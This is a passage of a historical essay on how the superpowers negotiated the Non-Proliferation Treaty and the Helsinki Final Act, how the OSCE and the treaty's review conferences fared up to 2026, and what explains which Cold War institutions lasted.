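The two governments had avoided mentioning NATO's arrangements in the text, so they still had to deal with what it meant for those arrangements. In April 1967 the Americans gave the Soviets four questions that allies had asked about the treaty, along with the American answers. According to the answers, the treaty did not cover nuclear planning in NATO, American weapons on allied soil, or the transfer of delivery systems without warheads, and it would not stop a future European federation from inheriting British or French weapons.

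Alberque, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, says the Soviets received this paper without comment. But Timerbaev remembers that on 27 May Roshchin told the Americans orally that the Soviet Union would not be bound by a one-sided interpretation, particularly on a European federation. William Foster, who led the American delegation, answered that Washington was not asking for Soviet agreement. But the Americans had also warned that they could not ratify the treaty if Moscow objected. Moscow did not object publicly when Rusk gave the Senate the same interpretation in July 1968.

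Selezneva, in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, borrows the phrase "an agreement to disagree" to describe this outcome. The phrase fairly describes the legal outcome, but less so the political one, because Moscow knew exactly what NATO was doing and signed anyway. Since 2014 Russia has accused NATO of violating the treaty by training non-nuclear allies to use American weapons. The negotiating history is strong evidence against the charge, but Russia can still make it because the negotiators never wrote down that this was allowed.

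### Allies first, then everyone else

The United States kept its allies closely informed. It discussed the draft in NATO from October 1966, and in January 1967 Foster went to Bonn to answer twelve detailed questions. That spring the Geneva committee paused for eight weeks so the Americans could consult their allies further. The Soviet Union told its own allies much less, according to the Wilson Center essay.

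The hardest remaining question was inspection. Six West European countries already inspected one another's civilian plants through Euratom and did not want the IAEA to do it again. Because all six belonged to NATO, Moscow suspected that they wanted to avoid real inspection. The Wilson Center essay dates the first joint draft to January 1967, but by then Washington and Moscow had agreed on only parts of the text. On 24 August 1967 the two co-chairs submitted separate but identical drafts, with Article III, on safeguards, left blank. Publishing an incomplete treaty showed that they agreed on the main point and put pressure on everyone to settle the rest.

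In November the Americans offered an article, worked out with Euratom's members, that let states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or together. The Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov said that senior officials in Moscow saw this as an ultimatum. He later complained that the Politburo was a bad place to settle a technical question. But he thought only a month or two were left, because the non-nuclear countries were "ganging up" on both superpowers. The Soviets accepted the American text in mid-January 1968.

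### What the other countries won

The August draft had no separate article on disarmament. Mexico was the first to propose one, and its proposal became Article VI. That article commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Mexico and other countries also pressed for a share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the superpowers then thought might be useful for digging canals and similar work. This demand led to Article V, which nobody has used.

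The treaty's duration was another compromise. The United States wanted it to last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the world would change, so the United States accepted an initial term of 25 years. The treaty also provided for conferences every five years to review how it was working.

Mexico asked for more when the General Assembly took up the text in the spring of 1968. The State Department told its diplomats to keep a "common front" with the Soviets against any amendments. It objected most to a proposal to negotiate a halt to making and improving nuclear weapons, which it considered impossible to verify. The two superpowers conceded some changes to Articles IV and V but kept Article VI vague, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American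 records.

The other countries therefore won more on civilian technology, where the superpowers sacrificed little, than on disarmament. Article VI has no deadline and does not specify any weapons that countries must give up. Even so, it has given non-nuclear states a legal basis for complaint ever since.

India wanted a freeze on the superpowers' arsenals and stronger guarantees against attack. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told a Canadian diplomat that, with China and Pakistan as India's neighbours, she had to keep the nuclear option open. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Australia's prime minister disliked giving up the nuclear option for 25 years. The General Assembly nevertheless endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 with 95 votes in favour, and more than fifty states signed it on 1 July. It took effect in March 1970.

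### Equal authors?

Historians disagree about how far the treaty was a joint effort. The Wilson Center essay says the Soviet Union and the United States designed the treaty's architecture together. *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966-1968*, a Wilson Center summary of a talk by the historian Jonathan Hunt, says Moscow "mostly played a supporting role". In this view, Soviet cooperation was necessary, but the treaty depended more on American alliances and support from newly independent countries.

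There is a strong case that the two sides wrote Articles I and II as equals. Each rejected the other's wording several times, and neither could have imposed the result. Timerbaev thinks the Americans moved further, since they had to overcome objections from West Germany and from their own officials. He was a Soviet negotiator, but the American retreat from the fleet supports his view. The Americans wrote the safeguards article, by contrast, with their European allies, and Moscow accepted it after resisting for two months.

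The two governments were close to equals in writing the treaty, but Hunt's view is more convincing on what happened after the drafting. Many of the countries most able to build a bomb were American allies, so Washington had to do most of the persuading and offer most of the security guarantees to make the treaty effective. Moscow mainly applied pressure. In October 1968, for example, Gromyko warned Japan that a Japanese bomb would be a serious security concern for the Soviet Union.

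### Romania resists, and China stays away

Romania was the Soviet Union's one difficult ally in Geneva. According to Timerbaev, Romanian delegates told Western diplomats what happened in the bloc's private meetings, so the Soviets stopped giving the Romanians the more sensitive information.

Romania's leaders, Nicolae Ceaușescu and Ion Gheorghe Maurer, took their objections to Moscow in March 1967. They wanted the treaty to require steps toward disarmament, and wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack countries without nuclear weapons. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the treaty was aimed mainly at West Germany and that the Soviet Union's own weapons protected its allies. Brezhnev warned that the bomb would spread without a treaty. Maurer answered that at least Romania's hands would not be tied, and Brezhnev asked whether this meant Romania planned to build a bomb.

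A year later, at a meeting in Sofia, Romania still refused to sign the bloc's joint declaration of support. Ceaușescu asked for reviews every five years, among other changes. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin answered that if you keep tightening a screw, you might strip the thread. Romania still signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Its objections were close to those of Mexico and India, which suggests that the treaty divided countries with nuclear weapons from those without them as much as it divided East from West.

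China had exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and was now hostile to both superpowers. It had no seat in the Geneva committee or, until 1971, in the UN, so it took no part in the drafting. Beijing denounced the treaty as a US and Soviet attempt to make their dominance permanent. Soviet officials had expected China to call the treaty proof of collusion and decided that the benefits were worth the embarrassment. An invitation probably would not have changed China's mind, because it rejected the idea of a closed nuclear club, not just particular clauses.

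China joined the IAEA in 1984, when it was preparing to import nuclear power reactors, and joined the treaty in March 1992. By then it wanted foreign technology and was trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognized nuclear power outside it.

The terms made it easy for China to join. Because it had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, it entered as a nuclear-weapon state, kept its arsenal and did not have to accept general inspections. It received the same rights as the two countries that drafted the treaty, although it had spent more than twenty years attacking it. American officials concluded that in the early 1980s, before it joined, China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme, including with a bomb design. Earlier membership might not have prevented this,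 but it would have made such help a clear violation.

### Seven exporters in London

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research. India had not signed the treaty and so had not broken it, but the test showed that exporters needed stricter rules.

The United States approached the other main nuclear suppliers. The Soviet Union fairly readily agreed to take part, while France hesitated and insisted on secrecy. In 1975 the three countries met in London with Britain, Canada, Japan and West Germany, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the group published its guidelines in 1978, it had fifteen members, including Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

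The guidelines required countries buying listed nuclear equipment to promise not to use it for any explosive, to accept IAEA safeguards on it, to protect it from theft, and not to pass it on without similar conditions. Suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the two routes to bomb material.

The main dispute divided the Western allies, and the Soviet Union sided with Britain and Canada. All three wanted to sell only to countries that placed all their nuclear activities under safeguards. France and West Germany, which had large export contracts at stake, refused. The group did not adopt the stricter rule until 1992.

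The Soviet Union was therefore helping to write export controls in London while COCOM, in Paris, was restricting exports to the Soviet Union. The London controls were meant to stop countries such as India and Brazil from acquiring plutonium, which would have benefited neither superpower. Soviet officials already required their own customers to return spent reactor fuel. The group held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991, but its guidelines remained in use through the worst years of US-Soviet relations in the 1980s. China joined the group in 2004.

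### How well has the treaty lasted?

Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The invasion delayed American ratification and made West Germany and Italy more reluctant to sign. The US Senate still approved the treaty in March 1969, by 83 votes to 15, and West Germany signed that November under a new chancellor, Willy Brandt. Both superpowers stayed in the treaty through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the arms race of the 1980s.

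When the 25-year term ended in 1995, members extended the treaty indefinitely. Timerbaev notes that the nuclear powers first had to reaffirm their commitment to eliminating their arsenals. The deadline had given the other members some leverage, which they traded for promises that they again could not enforce under the treaty.

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than governments feared. In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as fifteen countries had reasons to build the bomb. Only five more countries have built it: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty, while the first three have never joined. It is uncertain how much credit the treaty deserves. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who thinks domestic politics may have mattered more than international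 rules.

An official American study described in May 1968 how a member of the treaty could legally develop most of what it needed for a bomb, a condition the study called "nuclear pregnancy", then leave and build one. Leaving requires only three months' notice and an explanation. North Korea exposed this weakness when it joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

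The review conferences are in worse condition than the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward for a decision.

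*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that a single regional issue also caused each of the two previous failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Goodman concludes that review conferences should not concentrate on regional issues. That change might produce a document more often, but Viet said delegates also had difficulties with other parts of the 2026 text. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) also finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

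Viet called a third failure "disastrous". Its legal effect is small, since the treaty's obligations and the IAEA's inspections do not depend on a review document. The political damage may be greater, because countries without nuclear weapons can use these conferences to press the five recognized nuclear powers to keep their treaty promise on disarmament.

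## What did East and West trade in the Helsinki Final Act?

At a European security conference held by 35 governments from 1973 to 1975, the Soviet Union obtained a qualified acceptance of Europe's postwar borders and in return made promises on human rights. Moscow had begun asking for such a conference in 1954. The Non-Proliferation Treaty eased its fear of a West German bomb but did not address the borders. After 1945 Poland had taken over German land as far west as the Oder and Neisse rivers, the Soviet Union had moved its own frontier west, and no peace treaty with Germany had confirmed either change.

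### A treaty for Europeans only

Molotov presented the first version in Berlin on 10 February 1954, at a meeting of the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers. His draft treaty, reproduced in CVCE's *Draft general European Treaty on collective security in Europe* (2013), would have been open to every European state, including East and West Germany. Members would have had to help any member under attack, and could not have belonged to an alliance whose purposes contradicted the treaty's. The United States and communist China could have sent observers.

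The proposed Soviet treaty would have given Moscow an argument against NATO while leaving out the United States, NATO's strongest member. The Western ministers first wanted free elections throughout Germany, and they wanted a united Germany to be free to choose its alliances (*Statement by the Foreign Ministers of the Western Powers*, German History in Documents and Images, 1954). In March 1954 the Soviet government offered to let the United States join the treaty and suggested that the Soviet Union might itself join NATO. The West rejected both ideas. According to NATO (1955), the Soviet conditions for talks on Germany were a collective-security pact and the end of the Paris Agreements, which allowed West Germany to rearm. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, and Moscow founded the Warsaw Pact days later.

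### Germany first

The Warsaw Pact revived the proposal in 1966 and by 1970 had accepted that the United States and Canada would take part. *The Helsinki Process* (2019), a staff overview from the Helsinki Commission, a US government agency, cites their exclusion from the earlier proposal as a major reason for its rejection.

West Germany's new policy towards the East removed the larger obstacle. Under Chancellor Willy Brandt, West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970 that accepted the existing frontiers as inviolable. The four occupying powers agreed in 1971 to make travel to and from West Berlin easier. According to Hakkarainen, Thomas Brimelow, a senior British official, had told the West Germans in December 1970 that the conference depended on them, because they were judging the Berlin terms and negotiating with East Germany.

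NATO governments refused to prepare for the conference until there was an agreement on Berlin, and Moscow refused to bring that agreement into force until West Germany ratified the Moscow treaty. The West German parliament approved the treaty in May 1972, the Berlin agreement took effect in June, and preparatory talks opened near Helsinki in November. The West also obtained separate talks on reducing conventional forces, of which the Soviet Union had more. Those talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

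By then the German treaties had given Moscow much of what it wanted on borders, but it still hoped for an endorsement from the whole continent.

### Thirty-five equal states

Every European state except Albania took part. Under the rules, they met as equals and "outside military alliances", a phrase that Romania valued because it implied that Moscow did not speak for its allies. The chair rotated, and decisions required consensus. The talks that produced the IAEA's statute were an earlier multilateral East-West negotiation, although the OSCE's *Helsinki Summit 1975* calls the Geneva stage the first.

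The consensus rule gave small states leverage. Malta delayed the end of the negotiations in July 1975 to get stronger language on the Mediterranean, while leaders waited to learn whether they would travel to Helsinki. Finland, Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Yugoslavia often drafted compromises between the two blocs.

The Final Act is a political commitment, not a treaty. Governments did not ratify it, and they stated in the text that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. This suited the West, which did not want to give Moscow the German peace treaty it had never obtained. It also meant that no court could hold the Soviet government to its promises on human rights.

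### Three baskets

Delegates sorted their proposals into groups called baskets. The first covered security and contained ten principles for relations between states. The second covered trade, science and the environment, and the third covered human contacts, information, culture and education.

| Subject | What Moscow wanted | What Western governments wanted | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders | Permanent acceptance | Room for German unification | No assault on borders, but peaceful change by agreement |
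| Human rights | Little beyond general language | A principle of equal rank | The seventh of ten equal principles, one after non-intervention |
| Contacts and information | Subject to each state's laws | Specific steps | Specific steps, mostly worded as intentions |
| Manoeuvres | Short notice, narrow border zone | Early notice over a wide area | 21 days' notice above 25,000 troops |

West Germany cared most about the wording on frontiers. It could accept that nobody would attack a frontier, but not that its frontier with East Germany was permanent. The Soviets agreed to a sentence allowing frontiers to change peacefully as long as it stayed out of the principle on frontiers, so it went into the principle on sovereignty. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Gromyko were still bargaining over the sentence's wording in early 1975. Before the summit, President Gerald Ford declared that the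 United States had never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

In the third basket, governments promised to treat applications for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit". They also agreed to ease marriages between citizens of different countries, make foreign newspapers easier to obtain, and improve conditions for foreign journalists. Western Europeans pushed these points harder than Kissinger did. According to the Helsinki Commission, he admitted in 2005 that he had not expected them to matter so much.

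Moscow tried to make all this depend on national law. A compromise in July 1974 recognized each state's right to determine its own laws, and under the final principle, governments would respect their international obligations when they used that right.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that several members of the Politburo disliked the third basket, which covered humanitarian issues. Gromyko reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house. Moscow could also invoke the principle of non-intervention, and Brezhnev wanted his summit. Soviet newspapers printed the whole Act, so citizens could read what their government had signed.

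The rule on military manoeuvres was modest. Governments would give notice of large manoeuvres so that nobody would mistake them for the start of an invasion or use them to disguise one. In the Soviet Union the rule applied only within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary.

### The monitors

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record Soviet violations of the Act. They collected complaints from prisoners' families, religious believers, and people refused permission to emigrate, and sent reports to the governments that had signed. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 cited the Final Act in January 1977.

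The police arrested Orlov that February and another member, Anatoly Shcharansky, in March. Courts sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp followed by five of exile, and Shcharansky to thirteen years in prison and camps. In September 1982 the few members who were still free closed the group. Jewish emigration, which Western governments used to measure compliance, fell from about 51,000 in 1979 to under 1,000 in 1984.

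The Final Act provided for a meeting in Belgrade in 1977 to review how governments were carrying it out. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, who had negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, raised individual cases by name. This annoyed the Soviets and some of his allies, and the delegates agreed on little except to meet again in Madrid. The Madrid meeting lasted from 1980 to 1983, through the war in Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. It produced slightly stronger commitments and a mandate for talks in Stockholm on military confidence, and closed about a week after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007.

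The reviews therefore continued while relations were very bad, but they did not protect the people who were monitoring the promises.

### Inspectors near Minsk

The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984 and made little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, changed the Soviet position on inspection. In the September 1986 agreement, governments promised 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The rules covered Europe as far east as the Ural mountains.

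A government that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. In August 1987 American officers inspected Soviet manoeuvres near Minsk. Moscow had rejected foreign inspectors in 1946 and had insisted in 1966 that any visit to a base on the Moon be arranged in advance, but it now let them watch its own army. The agreement was again political rather than legal, so the states had agreed to strict rules without a treaty.

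The Helsinki Commission notes that parallel meetings in Ottawa, Budapest and Bern on human rights and contacts between people produced no agreement. Gorbachev shifted his position on military questions before he did so on these issues.

### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

The political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the best-known case for the Act's influence in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). He argues that dissidents could cite commitments their governments had accepted, which made their demands harder to dismiss as foreign or criminal. Dissidents passed evidence to Western activists and legislators, who kept human rights on the diplomatic agenda, and Soviet reformers came to see compliance as the way to normal relations with Europe. The Helsinki Commission goes further and says the process played "a pivotal role" in ending the Cold War, though the commission owes its existence to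 that process.

The best evidence for this view comes from the Vienna review meeting of 1986 to 1989. The Soviet government proposed holding a human rights conference in Moscow, and Western governments made their consent depend on Soviet conduct. During the talks, the Soviet government released many political prisoners, let far more people emigrate, and stopped jamming Western radio stations.

Historians who stress economics begin with the communist states' economic weakness. Soviet growth had slowed, military spending was a heavy burden, and oil prices roughly halved in 1986. Poland and Hungary owed Western banks and governments more than they could comfortably repay. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin argues that most of these governments collapsed from within and that, outside Poland, the organized opposition was small. Gorbachev's choices also mattered greatly. He loosened censorship,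 allowed contested elections and, in 1989, did not send troops to save Eastern Europe's communist governments.

The timing suggests that Gorbachev and the economy explain the end of communist rule better than the Act does. Repression increased in the ten years after the Act was signed in 1975, and by 1982 the police had destroyed the Moscow group. Albania stayed outside the process until 1991, yet its communists lost power soon after the others. Romania signed the Act, but Nicolae Ceaușescu's government remained among the harshest in the bloc until its violent end in December 1989. Neither case is decisive, because the revolutions spread from one country to the next.

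The Act probably affected how the change happened more than whether it happened. It gave Western governments an agreed list of demands to make when a Soviet leader wanted their approval. It also gave a cause and contacts abroad to people such as Václav Havel, a founder of Charter 77 who became Czechoslovakia's president in 1989. The Act did little to preserve the borders Moscow had wanted to secure. Its sentence on borders allowed changes made peacefully and by agreement, and the two German states united that way in October 1990.

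### From conference to organization

At first the conference had no headquarters, and the states had to agree at each review meeting whether to hold another. A summit in Paris in November 1990 gave it permanent offices, and in 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It now has 57 participating states, whose foreign ministers take turns chairing it for a year. A Permanent Council meets in Vienna, an office in Warsaw observes elections, and field missions work in countries with conflicts or weak institutions.

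Members also created some exceptions to consensus. In 1992 they agreed to act without the consent of a state that grossly violated its commitments, and they suspended Yugoslavia that July. They have not used this rule against Russia. Every state except the accused must still agree, so Russia's ally Belarus could block them. Another exception, the Moscow Mechanism of 1991, lets a group of states send experts to investigate human rights concerns. In March 2022, 45 states used it with Ukraine's support, and the experts reported clear patterns of Russian violations of the laws of war.

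### One objection among 57

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia refused to extend the OSCE mission that had monitored the front line in the country's east since 2014, and the mission ended that March. Russia then blocked the OSCE's other office in Ukraine, which closed in June. Other governments replaced some of that office's work with a programme that needed no consensus because they funded it voluntarily. Russia still held three members of the monitoring mission in December 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

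The OSCE also had no approved annual budget from 2022 until March 2026, so each month it could spend only a twelfth of its 2021 budget, about €11.5 million, while prices rose. Russia was the main obstacle. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein attributes its vetoes mainly to its quarrel with the Warsaw office (*OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*, 2026). Armenia and Azerbaijan also blocked budgets over Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory they had fought for. The United States then demanded a cut of more than 10 percent and threatened to leave.

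The 2026 budget was €123.1 million, 10.9 percent less than in 2021. The OSCE (2026) expected more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff to lose their jobs. Members agreed on the 2027 budget much sooner, on 27 November 2026.

Appointments have caused similar trouble. Russia stopped Estonia, a NATO member, from becoming chair for 2024, and Malta stepped in a few weeks before the year began. Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026) lists Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway as the declared candidates for 2027. Some Western governments objected to Azerbaijan over human rights, Xinhua reported, citing Reuters. Switzerland, the chair for 2026, proposed choosing the chairs for the next three years at once. A large majority supported the idea, but the ministers' meeting in Lugano ended on 4 December without consensus.

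The Swiss official Alexandre Fasel warned that without a chair after 31 December there would be no Permanent Council, no committee meetings and no decisions (Noovo Info, *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence*, 2026). Consultations were due to continue in Vienna the following week (Ziegler, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*, 2026).

### Survival, membership and work

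The conference and its successor, the OSCE, have survived for 51 years, and members have now funded the OSCE through 2027. But without a chair, it could be unable to give its staff new instructions, even if it could still pay them.

The OSCE's record on membership is even better. No state has ever withdrawn, although Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said in December 2026 that the organization was losing its reason to exist. Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, advises against suspending members because the OSCE would lose its value as a place for dialogue. She recommends more flexible procedures and more voluntary funding, but warns against letting donors reserve the money for their own priorities. Her advice is sensible for keeping programmes running, but it would not give the OSCE more influence over Moscow.

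The OSCE has done worst at its original work on European security. In February 2022, Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to demand an explanation for the Russian forces massing near its border. Russia did not attend the meeting Ukraine then called, and it invaded days later. The OSCE still observes elections and runs missions in the Balkans and Central Asia. It decides by consensus, which has the same effect as the veto in the Security Council and Russia's objections at Wassenaar, except that any of the OSCE's 57 governments can stop a budget or close a mission by refusing to renew its mandate.

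## What explains which institutions lasted?

No state withdrew from the Helsinki process, but the process did little to prevent wars in Europe. Other institutions had similarly uneven results. The table compares them up to 1991 and lists Comecon and Intersputnik, which Moscow founded, as Soviet alternatives.

| Institution | Soviet position at the founding | Decision rule | Intrusion on Moscow | Soviet alternative | Survived to 1991 | Moscow stayed in | Work continued in bad times |
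|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, 1944 | Absent, joined in 1970 | Majority | Low | Bilateral air agreements | Yes | Yes, from 1970 | Yes |
| United Nations, 1945 | Founding member | Majority, with five vetoes in the Security Council | Low | None comparable | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| IMF and World Bank, 1945 | Drafter that did not ratify | Votes weighted by money | High: gold, data, exchange rates | State trading, hope of an American loan | Yes | Never joined | Yes, without Moscow |
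| UNESCO, 1945 | Absent, joined in 1954 | Majority | Low | Bilateral exchanges | Yes | Yes, from 1954 | Partly |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Negotiator that refused | No veto on punishment | Very high: foreign control of plants | Its own bomb | Never began | – | – |
| WHO, 1948 | Founding member | Majority | Low | Direct medical aid | Yes | Absent 1949–57 | Yes, above all on smallpox |
| OEEC, 1948 | Invited, left the talks | Agreement of interested members | High: joint planning | Comecon | Yes, as the OECD | Never joined | Yes, without Moscow |
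| COCOM, 1950 | Target | Unanimity | Not applicable | Own industry, espionage | Yes | Never eligible | Yes, against Moscow |
| IAEA, 1957 | Founding member, after a Western first draft | Majority | Low: no duty to accept inspectors | Bilateral nuclear aid | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Invited, declined | Votes weighted by use | Low | Own satellites, then Intersputnik | Yes | Never joined, but used it | Yes |
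| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Co-drafter | Two-power deal, then UN approval | Very low | Acting alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Co-drafter | Two-power deal, then UN approval | Very low: no duty to accept inspectors | Direct pressure on other states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Co-drafter | Two-power deal, then UN approval | Very low: no inspectors | Secret weapons programme | Yes | Yes | No: Moscow broke it |
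| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Founding member | Agreement of all | Low | Its own export rules | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Helsinki process, 1975 | Founding member | Consensus | High on paper, without legal force | Treaties with West Germany | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Inmarsat, 1976 | Founding member | Votes weighted by investment, with a cap | Low | Own satellites | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every arrangement that governments actually created still existed in 1991, whether or not Moscow belonged to it, so we can learn little from their survival about the value of including a rival. Whether the Soviet Union stayed in the bodies it joined varies only slightly more, since it walked out of only the WHO and later returned. We can learn more from which offers Moscow accepted and whether the work continued when relations were bad.

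### Shared danger

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that a shared danger can keep rivals in the same institution. Moscow feared a West German bomb, and China's 1964 nuclear test alarmed Washington. According to McDonnell, both governments then came to fear that each new nuclear power would push its neighbours to build their own weapons.

The Baruch Plan is harder to explain this way. Nuclear war already threatened both the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, but each saw the bomb as protection against the other. The dangers that led to lasting cooperation, such as smallpox, hijacking and the spread of nuclear weapons, came mostly from sources other than the rival.

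In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that widespread nuclear restraint requires the superpowers to act together, like a cartel, and coerce some states into giving up the bomb. The superpowers can do this only if most other states comply voluntarily as part of a bargain. Acting together also protects each superpower from exploitation. If Washington alone had pressured its allies, it would have strained its alliances while Moscow benefited. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states did not join the Nonproliferation Treaty or broke its rules.

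The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, objects that Coe and Vaynman's account of why the collusion began gives too much weight to France's quarrel with NATO and China's with Moscow. He stresses Soviet fear of West Germany and the growing equality of the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The fear is well documented, but the growing equality fits the timing less well, because the two governments settled the core of the treaty in 1966, when the United States still had far more long-range missiles. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes a broader motive for both powers, which used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

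If the theory is right, the treaty should weaken when the great powers stop cooperating. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is already eroding the treaty.

### Relative gains

A country may refuse to cooperate with a rival, even when both would benefit, because it expects the rival to benefit more. The Outer Space Treaty avoided this problem because neither side gave up anything it valued and neither gained a military lead.

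McDonnell makes relative gains one of three conditions for nuclear cooperation between great powers. The other two are that leaders think in years or decades and that cheating is hard to hide. He draws these conditions from three cases:

- **Open Skies, 1955.** Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft fly over each other's territory to check for preparations for war. Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later.
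- **The test moratorium, 1958–61.** Both governments stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. The pause held for almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing.
- **NATO's nuclear arrangements, 1964–66.** The two governments reached the compromise that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

The moratorium shows how a condition that an agreement depends on can fail after the agreement begins. American officials accepted the pause believing they could readily detect secret tests, but later learned they could not. Eisenhower hoped scientists from both sides would settle the facts, but Soviet experts, under political pressure, used their training to attack the American arguments.

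Three nuclear cases, chosen partly because their outcomes differed, can suggest which conditions help an institution last but can hardly prove it. The role of leaders' long time horizons is especially hard to test, because historians may infer those horizons from the leaders' cooperation.

The Helsinki Final Act fits the condition on relative gains poorly. Moscow hoped to secure its position in Eastern Europe, while Western governments hoped to loosen it. They could still agree because they wanted different things and each thought the exchange worthwhile. Helsinki also shows that exposing a violation is not enough to stop it. The Soviet government kept arresting the Moscow monitors even though the arrests were public, because it expected the consequences to be minor. McDonnell allows for this by asking whether the consequences of being caught outweigh the benefit of cheating.

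McDonnell also explains why cooperation usually has modest results. Great powers rarely sign agreements that would weaken them against a rival, and agreements that require bigger changes usually need intrusive checks.

### A fair share of control

Inmarsat best supports the view that a rival needs a fair share of control. Moscow accepted 11 percent of the votes there after declining an offer that would have given it 0.5 percent in Intelsat. But Moscow stayed in UNESCO, where its bloc was a small minority without a veto.

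Moscow probably sought more control in institutions where a hostile majority could do it more harm. UNESCO could pass resolutions that Moscow disliked, but the Security Council could order sanctions or the use of force, and a satellite consortium could spend its members' money on American contractors.

Giving a member control over an institution can also prevent the institution from working. The veto kept the Soviet Union in the UN, but it also blocked much of what the Security Council was supposed to do. A fair share of control is therefore a better explanation of why Moscow joined than of whether the institutions kept working.

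### Founding during a thaw

The IAEA is the best evidence for founding an institution during a thaw, since Moscow joined the talks only after Stalin's death. But the Americans and Soviets wrote the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty while supporting opposite sides in Vietnam. *Into the bargain*, a study of nuclear diplomacy from 1958 to 1970, argues that détente was "more the result of international nuclear diplomacy than its cause". It also suggests that the war helped the treaty, because Johnson gave up NATO's planned nuclear fleet partly to quiet antiwar opinion at home.

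Good relations at the start also did not guarantee later membership. The wartime alliance produced the Bretton Woods agreements, which Moscow never ratified. COCOM, by contrast, depended on hostility. According to *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), American officials had little success in changing their allies' priorities until the Korean War. Improved relations can make it easier to begin talks, but they only weakly predict whether the resulting institution will last.

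### The cost of absence

The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed both superpowers. Without the United States, it would have done little to restrain West Germany, and without the Soviet Union, it would have left a major nuclear supplier free to help others. ICAO's history also fits this explanation, because Moscow joined once hijackings and Aeroflot's foreign routes had increased the disadvantages of staying out.

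A country loses less by staying out of an institution if it can still get the service. In a review of Christina L. Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs*, Stone (2023) recounts that after the Universal Postal Union expelled South Africa in the 1980s, the country's leaders found some comfort in the fact that Taiwan was also outside the union and its mail still arrived. Moscow could likewise use Intelsat's satellites without joining.

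The IAEA fits this explanation least well, because the United States had been ready to found it without the Soviet Union, yet both stayed. A government may join an institution even when staying out would do it little harm, as long as joining would do it even less.

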